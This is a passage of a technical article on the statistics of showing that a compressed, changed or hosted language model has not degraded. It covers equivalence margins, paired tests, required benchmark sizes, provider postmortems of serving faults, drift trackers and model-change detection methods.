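Singh calls a two-point margin a weak test, and many readers would expect "negligible" to mean less than two points. Testing for a one-point margin takes four times as many items. The required item counts are for non-inferiority tests and assume no true loss, so showing equivalence in both directions would take more items.

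The choice of margin changed Singh's count. For ten days, the published audit listed four claims as falling short because Singh had treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin. No source had adopted such a margin, so Singh withdrew this reading and returned to a two-point margin throughout.

A 100-item subset is still too small to meet Singh's standard, which requires more than 500 items even at MUSR's median discordance of 3.4 percent, the lowest in the survey.

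### Faults that a provider's evaluations missed

A hosted model's output can get worse without any change to the model itself. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, all from August and early September of that year.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8 percent of that model's requests. A routine change on August 29 sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

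The second fault, from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

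Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking some responses by hand, and releasing changes to small groups first. It writes that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations. Users complained, but each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

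The routing fault would have been very hard to see in an overall score. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the affected requests. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points if 0.8 percent of requests were affected, and by 3.2 points if 16 percent were. With 10 percent discordance, a test with 80 percent power would need about 240,000 items to detect the smaller drop and about 600, all run during the worst hour, to detect the larger one. An engineer who suspected the long-input servers could send ordinary requests directly to them and would need only about 40 items, as when testing a damaged skill separately.

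The average also did not show how unevenly the fault affected users. After one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the servers customers use. This is especially important for catching routing faults, because a benchmark run on a correctly configured server will never detect them.

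### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, but it had decided the extra speed was worth it. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic and its users disagreed about how large a loss was immaterial.

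The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A benchmark that runs each task without a long pause cannot trigger the bug, however many tasks it contains.

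The third change is the most relevant to the question of small subsets. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final response. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions on the evaluations it had chosen. When it later tested individual lines of the instructions on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

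Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor an error interval for that drop, and running more evaluations makes it more likely that one score falls by chance. But two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Removing one sentence also had little downside, so it was reasonable to act before the evidence was conclusive.

### Trackers that test every day

Outsiders have tried to catch such faults by running a benchmark repeatedly. The tracker MarginLab runs 50 software tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro through Claude Code each day and combines the results by week and month. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8 points to be significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. At 50 tasks a day, those samples take a day, a week and four weeks to collect.

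The threshold for 50 tasks is about the 95 percent margin of error for a single pass rate near 50 percent, which works for comparing one day with a precisely known baseline. Comparing two separate four-week periods would raise the four-week threshold from 2.3 points to about 3.3, because both periods would contribute error. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, adding more runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

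Testing daily also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model does not change and each day's test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79 percent, or 53 percent counting only apparent losses. The tracker could keep the chance of any false alarm over the month at about 5 percent by raising its daily threshold to roughly 22 points, but it would then miss almost all but very large losses. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated looks at accumulating data, handle this better.

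An error in the baseline causes a more persistent problem. If the baseline was measured in a week when scores were high by chance, every later week will tend to look like a decline, and the repeated alarms may look like independent evidence although they all come from the same mistake.

Pooling results across days reduces noise, but it helps only if the fault lasts. The table shows the chance of reporting a significant drop under MarginLab's thresholds, assuming the baseline is known precisely and the results are independent.

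| Fault | One affected day, 50 tasks | One week, 350 tasks | Four weeks, 1,400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point drop that lasts throughout | 11% | 53% | 99% |
| Fifteen-point drop that lasts two days | 57% | 42% | 15% |

The two-day fault lowers the average by 4.3 points over a week but by only 1.1 over four weeks, so the extra good days shrink the measured drop faster than the extra tasks reduce the noise. Claude Code's word limits lasted four days, in which the tracker would run about 200 tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be around seven points, more than twice the drop that Anthropic found. A fault that peaks for an hour, as the routing error did, could also fall between two daily runs.

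More frequent testing would help, but it costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day.

### Testing whether the model changed at all

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a different method, which does not require knowing the correct answers. A user collects responses to the same prompts from a hosted model and from a trusted reference, which could be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The user then tests whether the two sets could come from the same distribution.

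To measure the distance between the distributions, Gao and colleagues count how many positions in two responses contain the same token. Let $k(y,y')$ be this similarity for two responses to the same prompt, $P$ the reference distribution and $Q$ the service's distribution. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb E_{P,P}[k]+\mathbb E_{Q,Q}[k]-2\,\mathbb E_{P,Q}[k]$$

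The first two terms are the average similarity within each group of responses, and the third is the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the user can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single word. The reference outputs "big" half the time and "large" half the time, while the service outputs "big" 90 percent of the time and "large" 10 percent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.50, two service answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.50. The distance is $0.50+0.82-2\times0.50=0.32$. The service's model has clearly changed, but its accuracy is the same if both words are correct.

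In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking (a slight bias in word choice that makes text traceable). Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's versions passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded the company.

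Finding a difference does not show that the service got worse. On programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems, because they failed in different ways. The other 20 versions passed the test, but that does not show that they were equivalent to Meta's weights.

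Chauvin and colleagues later made such tests cheaper and more sensitive by using the probabilities that some services return with each token. They repeatedly requested a single token and compared the average log probabilities before and after a possible model change. To evaluate the method, they made 290 altered versions of five models by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

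The single-token method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. A subset of 100 MMLU algebra questions, each asked ten times, reached 0.878. That test added up the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains and losses could not cancel out. A small subset can therefore be good at detecting that a model changed, even when its total score is weak evidence of whether the model got worse. Running the subset every hour would cost about $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the single-token method.

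Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They set a deliberately extreme threshold of 12 standard deviations above each service's recent average. They made roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so an ordinary 5 percent test would have raised almost 19,000 false alarms. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and they recommend following an alarm with a fuller investigation.

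Only about a quarter of services return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) works without them by searching for prompts on which the model's top two next tokens are almost tied. Dutta and colleagues use the same near-ties to explain flips. A tiny change can break the tie, so that the model always gives one answer instead of alternating between two. With five such prompts and three responses to each, the method had an AUC of 0.87 even for models that had gone through one fine-tuning step on one example. A single step is very unlikely to make a model noticeably worse, so a positive result from a test this sensitive is poor evidence of degradation.

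Over 23 days of monitoring, eight of 53 services showed lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Anyone relying on the old model's exact behavior had reason to complain, but many users may well have received better answers.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compared how often it chose each option. With five such questions and 250 requests, they detected most cases in which one of 16 models had been swapped for another. For some models, the test also rejected a service that was running the right model with slightly different settings.

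## Sample sizes and designs that would justify the claim

A developer who wants to publish a no-degradation claim has to make most of the decisions before seeing any results. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the target. The claim can cover a benchmark's own questions or the wider population they represent, and one compressed file or the method that produced it.
2. Choose a direction. A non-inferiority test is enough if only losses matter. A model that should behave like the original needs an equivalence test.
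3. Fix a margin and write down the reason for it.
4. Estimate the discordance rate from published results for similar changes, or from a pilot on randomly drawn items.
5. Calculate the number of items. If the budget is too small, widen the margin now, or plan to report an interval without claiming that nothing got worse.
6. Run the old and new model on the same items with the same prompts, scoring, software and hardware.
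7. Report the net difference with its interval, both flip rates, and every item's result for both models.

The last step takes little work, but developers easily get it wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results for individual problems in each test condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to rely on the averages of three runs. An item identifier in each results file would have allowed a paired test on 5,000 problems with no further model runs.

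### Where the margin comes from

Statistical methods cannot determine the margin. Users of *baymedr*, a software package for analyzing medical trials, rely on experts in the field or regulatory guidelines for it. In back-pain research, one accepted margin is 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale, the point at which patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal", according to *Making 'null effects' informative*.

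A developer can look for a similar point by comparing the extra work a loss would create with what quantization saves. Suppose a support bot handles 100,000 requests a month and each failure takes a person five minutes to fix. If the test items resemble those requests, a one-percentage-point loss adds 1,000 failures and about 83 hours of work a month.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of three points on a 100-point quality scale by noting that three points is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. The paper also reports results for margins of five and seven points. These reasons are better than most papers give, but they concern the noise in the ratings, and a reader might still care about a consistent three-point loss.

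The choice of margin can determine whether two systems count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compared six ways of setting up a math tutor, with 530 dialogues for each. Only three of the 15 pairs were equivalent with a five-point margin, but all 15 were with a ten-point margin.

### Required items by benchmark

Singh used the discordance rates from published compression results to calculate how many items each benchmark needs for a two-point margin. The first two columns below are Singh's counts, and the third corrects them for a two-sided claim.

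| Benchmark | Non-inferiority, median discordance | Non-inferiority, upper-quartile discordance | Equivalence (TOST), median discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2,164 | 4,005 | 3,000 |
| WinoGrande | 1,416 | 3,422 | 1,960 |
| GSM8K | 1,184 | 3,068 | 1,640 |
| IFEval | 800 | 1,108 | 1,110 |
| GPQA | 749 | 1,035 | 1,040 |
| HellaSwag | 695 | 1,538 | 960 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 681 | 928 | 940 |
| MUSR | 519 | 681 | 720 |
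| All pairings | 1,855 | 3,478 | 2,570 |

Singh labels the counts as requirements for TOST with 80 percent power, but, as explained earlier, they give that power only for non-inferiority. Equally accurate models would pass TOST about 60 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent, 1.282 has to replace 0.842 in the formula, and the count rises by a factor of

$$\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{(1.645+0.842)^2}\approx1.39$$

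The correction also reverses Singh's caveat that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence at the same margin. An ordinary two-sided test with 80 percent power to detect a two-point difference on MMLU needs about 2,750 items, which is more than the uncorrected equivalence figure of 2,164 but fewer than the corrected figure of 3,000.

Some benchmarks are too small for a two-point claim about the wider population. Even if a developer runs all 448 items in GPQA's main version, an equally accurate model passes the non-inferiority test only about 61 percent of the time and TOST about 22 percent. (The 1,192 GPQA items that Kübler and colleagues ran come from three overlapping versions of the benchmark.) GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are enough for non-inferiority at the median discordance rate but not for equivalence. All these figures assume no true loss, so a developer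 who expects a small loss needs more items.

Singh advises using the median for a typical case and the upper quartile for a cautious one. The upper quartile is usually the better choice, because a developer who underestimates the discordance rate will probably get an inconclusive result and have to start again. For fine-tuning, even the upper quartile may be too low, so a pilot is safer than a table based on compression.

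### Control runs

A test can also have flaws that adding items will not fix. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compares compressed models and includes checks for such flaws. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 rating points before the main run.

Kaplan ran the original model twice on each of 220 prompts. Both responses came from the same model, so the true average difference was zero. The measured difference was −0.05, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A second control used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or replaces them without changing the output distribution. During development, this control exposed two software bugs that would otherwise have looked like lower quality.

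Kaplan also included two altered models with known losses to check that the test could detect damage. The test detected both losses, although they were about twice as large as predicted. Developers who report no degradation rarely include such a check, but without one, a result of "no change" could mean that the scoring program was broken.

The same planning formula works for graded scores if the variance of the paired differences replaces the discordance rate. Kaplan's paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 prompts were more than enough for the overall claim, but most of the five subject areas had only 40. With the same standard deviation, a harmless change would pass in an area of that size only about 46 percent of the time, and 80 percent power would require 68 prompts.

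Measuring the areas separately was important because rounding one model's weights to 3 bits lowered its score by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step math.

### Several benchmarks at once

Developers usually run more than one benchmark, and the right way to combine the results depends on the claim. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for detecting a loss:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. It works best when the loss affects many benchmarks.
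- The max-drop test looks for damage to a single benchmark. For each one it calculates $(H-B)/\sqrt{H+B}$, where $H$ and $B$ are the numbers of harmful and beneficial flips. It then compares the largest value with simulations in which every flip is a fair coin toss.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into $-2\sum\ln p_i$, which grows when several benchmarks show moderate evidence of a loss.

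They report a loss if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5 percent. This can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent, though in their simulations it was usually lower. When they stored only the weights of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 8 bits, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the max-drop test gave 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013, because averaging had hidden a possible loss on one benchmark.

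To claim that no benchmark lost more than the margin, the developer has to run a non-inferiority test on each benchmark, and the model has to pass every test. The error rate doesn't need adjusting for the number of tests, because a model that lost more than the margin on one benchmark has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that benchmark's test, and therefore at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

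Requiring a change to pass every test lowers power. If a harmless change has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is only $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent. Raising that to 80 percent requires about 98 percent power on each test and 2.2 times as many items. At 10 percent discordance and a two-point margin, that is about 3,350 items per benchmark.

A claim with two margins requires far fewer items. The developer could claim a loss of at most two points on average and at most five on any one benchmark. About 535 items from each of the ten benchmarks would then give an 80 percent chance of passing every test, for a total of 5,350 items instead of 33,500. This claim would allow a four-point loss on a single benchmark, so the developer would need to justify the five-point limit separately.

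### Sampling some items more often than others

Stratified random sampling draws a fixed number of items at random from each subject. This guarantees that every subject is represented but barely reduces the error in the net difference, because most of that error comes from items within each subject flipping between right and wrong. If one skill that makes up 5 percent of a benchmark loses 20 points, stratifying by skill reduces the variance by about 2 percent.

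Sampling unstable items more heavily saves more. It offers a safer use for the unstable items that Kübler and colleagues identified in MMLU-Pro. Instead of dropping the stable items, a developer can keep testing some of them and give them more weight. The best sampling rate for each group is proportional to the square root of its discordance rate, a rule known as Neyman allocation. If $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the benchmark and $d_g$ its discordance rate, the planning formula uses

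$$\Bigl(\sum_g W_g\sqrt{d_g}\Bigr)^2$$

in place of the overall rate. For 4-bit weights, the unstable items flipped 31.1 percent of the time and the rest 6.8 percent. Testing the unstable ones about twice as often would reduce the required number of items from about 3,180 to 2,840, or 11 percent. The saving for the FP8 cache would be 14 percent.

Every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The developer then divides each selected item's result by that chance, so an item with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 items. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that this kind of weighting gives unbiased estimates for a fixed set of questions. Very small selection probabilities are risky because a single item can then dominate the estimate. If an MMLU item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, a harmful flip on that item would lower the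 estimated score by about seven points.

The anchor items in tinyBenchmarks do not meet this condition, because the other items have no chance of selection.

### Running each item more than once

A model that sometimes gets an item right and sometimes wrong adds noise, which repeated runs can reduce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* separates this noise from the variation between items. Adapted to a non-inferiority test, its formula is

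$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{m^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' average run-to-run variances on an item, $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the true change in the chance of a right answer. When each model is run once and the net difference is small, the bracket equals the discordance rate.

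In the paper's example, which uses 198 items, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example contains a small arithmetic error. It sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, but the variances and correlation it assumes give 1/12, which lowers the results to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

Kübler and colleagues' results on MATH show what repetition would save in practice. A plain rerun flipped 6.6 percent of items and the FP8 cache flipped 15.9 percent. If the compressed model is as noisy as the original, $\omega^2$ is about 9.3 percent. For a two-point margin, this gives:

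| Runs of each model per item | Items needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,458 | 2,458 |
| 2 | 1,948 | 3,896 |
| 4 | 1,693 | 6,772 |
| Unlimited | 1,438 | |

Running each item several times reduces the number of items needed but increases the total number of answers. If more items are available, testing new ones takes fewer answers than repeating old ones. Repetition is useful mainly when a benchmark has no more items, and even then it cannot reduce $\omega^2$.

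Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is not a good substitute for repeating each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns that this changes the model's behavior and can shift noise into the variance between items, which repetition cannot reduce. Suppose the chance of a right answer to a true-or-false question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature zero, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong, and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the paper recommends scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the run-to-run noise.

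### Predictions as a correction

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine predictions with unequal sampling. Their method uses other models' results to predict a new model's chance of answering each item correctly, and updates these predictions after every answer. Each draw $t$ then gives an estimate of the score on all $N$ items:

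$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat p_i+\frac{Y_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)}$$

The first term is the average prediction. In the second term, $I_t$ is the item drawn, $Y_{I_t}$ is 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 otherwise, and $q_t(I_t)$ is the chance of drawing that item. The final estimate is the average over all draws. As in AIPW, the second term corrects for errors in the predictions, so the estimate stays unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong.

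The method needed up to five times fewer items than uniform random sampling to produce an interval of the same width. Wu and colleagues suggest it for laboratories that monitor fine-tuned or quantized versions. That saving applies to estimating one model's score. A paired comparison already uses information about which items are hard, so the two savings would not simply multiply. The guarantee covers only the benchmark's own questions and holds approximately for large samples drawn with replacement.

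The same idea applies when people have to grade the answers. An automatic metric can score every answer, and human grades on a random sample can correct it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) recommends pairing the two systems' results here too, although it found that pairing helps less than it does with human grades alone.

### Related items

For related items, such as several questions about one passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a paired standard error that simplifies to

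$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\hat\Delta)\Bigr)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within group $c$ before squaring them, so flips in the same direction accumulate. On the reading benchmark DROP, grouping by passage made the standard error of a single model's score 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Because the number of items needed grows with the square of the standard error, these ratios mean about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2 times as many items. The increase may be smaller for a difference between two models, and a pilot that draws whole groups can measure it.

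If there are enough passages, the developer can avoid most of the problem in the final test by taking only one question from each. When the items are paraphrases of the same question, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. A developer who planned with such an error would need roughly three to six times as many items as planned. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that handles both pairing and groups.

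### Agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have few tasks, are expensive to run, and produce scores that vary a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise. One agent still had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and its average score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

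They calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. A one-sided non-inferiority test would take seven runs for a two-point margin and 28 for a one-point margin. At several hundred dollars a run, even the two-point test costs thousands of dollars.

These counts assume that the claim covers only the 500 tasks. A claim about software tasks in general also has to allow for $\omega^2$. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22 percent of tasks. With that much variation between runs, nine runs of each agent on 500 tasks are enough for a two-point margin only if the agents' true success rates on a task typically differ by less than about nine points. With unlimited runs, the limit is about 18 points.

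Tasks from the same code repository also tend to succeed or fail together. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) therefore groups tasks by repository in its analysis. Nguyen tested three changes to a small coding agent that had each beaten the original by 1.0 to 6.2 points in a first screen. On new tasks, with the pass rule fixed in advance, two scored slightly below the original. The third gained 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.04 was above the required 0.025. A developer who picks the best of several compressed versions on a small subset can likewise expect some of that version's advantage to disappear on new tasks.

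The unchanged agent failed 83 of the 128 tasks in all eight runs. No change could make it worse on those tasks, so a loss could show up only on the other 45. When a benchmark is too hard for the model, most of its tasks can't help detect degradation.

*AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, which takes 5,000 agent runs. It reports that methods such as comparing patterns of behavior, instead of only passes and failures, need five to 20 times fewer runs. Comparing behavior should detect changes sooner, but a change in behavior isn't necessarily a degradation.

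### Stopping early

Checking the results as they come in and stopping when the model passes makes a degraded model more likely to pass. If the true loss equals the margin and the developer tests after each of ten equal batches, the model passes at some point about one time in six, compared with one in 20 for a single test at the end.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops. One of their methods works like a series of bets, and it carries over to paired differences. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the loss is smaller than the margin $m$. After $n$ items drawn at random, the stake is

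$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(1+\lambda(D_i+m)\bigr)$$

With $m=0.02$ and a bet size $\lambda$ of 0.2, each beneficial flip multiplies the stake by 1.204, each harmful flip by 0.804 and each unchanged item by 1.004. If the true loss is at least two points, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop and claim non-inferiority as soon as the stake reaches 20.

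At 10 percent discordance, a harmless change would pass within about 1,200 items half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the developer has to plan for about 2,200 items, compared with 1,546 in a test of fixed size. Stopping early therefore helps when the number of items is flexible or when many changes are clearly good or bad. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found large savings of this kind on a leaderboard of 395 models, where identifying the top three took 6.2 percent of the full MMLU evaluation because most models were far from the boundary. Among the 20 strongest models alone, it took 31 percent.

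Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing the most informative questions as they went. On some datasets, drawing questions uniformly at random did better.

### A 100-item screen followed by a larger test

A small subset is most useful as the first of two stages. Suppose a developer has quantized a model and wants to claim that it lost less than two points on questions like those in MMLU. The developer first runs the original and quantized models on 100 random items and abandons the change if the quantized model gets at least six fewer right. The table shows how often the developer would abandon the change at this stage.

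| True loss (points) | Assumed discordance | Chance that the screen stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 12% | 44% |
| 10 | 20% | 85% |
| 15 | 25% | 98% |

The screen catches most very large losses but misses most small ones. It can only reject a change, so it never makes releasing a bad model more likely. A curated subset such as tinyBenchmarks could also serve as the screen, with its own threshold, but the discordance estimate for the next stage should come from randomly sampled items.

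Suppose seven of the 100 screening items flip from right to wrong and five flip from wrong to right. The new model is two items behind, which is close enough to go on to the second stage. So far the developer can say only that the screen found no large loss, because a loss of almost eight points is still consistent with the data. The estimated discordance rate is 12 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 20 percent. A cautious developer plans for 15 percent, an upper limit that the true rate should exceed only about one time in five. The formula then gives 2,319 items, and the developer draws a new sample of that size. If the true rate is 12 percent and the change is harmless, the new model has about an 82 percent chance of passing both stages.

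Three possible results of the second stage lead to different statements:

| Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Net difference (points) | Upper limit on the loss (points) | One-sided McNemar p-value | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 140 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 | The loss is less than two points on questions of this kind |
| 160 | 140 | −0.9 | 2.1 | 0.14 | The test neither found a loss nor ruled out one of two points |
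| 175 | 140 | −1.5 | 2.8 | 0.03 | The model got worse, possibly by more than two points |

The upper limits are one-sided, at 95 percent confidence. The first result supports release, but the developer should publish it with the margin and both flip rates, because about one item in eight still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

A larger test can also show that a loss is real but smaller than the margin, as happened with the puzzles that Choi and colleagues tested. With 9,000 items and 12 percent discordance, a measured loss of one point would be statistically significant, and its upper limit would be 1.6 points. The developer could then say that the model lost about a point, which is within the margin, but not that it lost nothing.

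The second result is the most awkward, because only a few more beneficial flips would have ruled out a two-point loss. If the developer adds 1,000 items and tests again at the same 5 percent level, the chance of wrongly passing a bad model rises above 5 percent. The developer can avoid this by planning a sequential test from the start, or by running a new test on fresh items and publishing both results.
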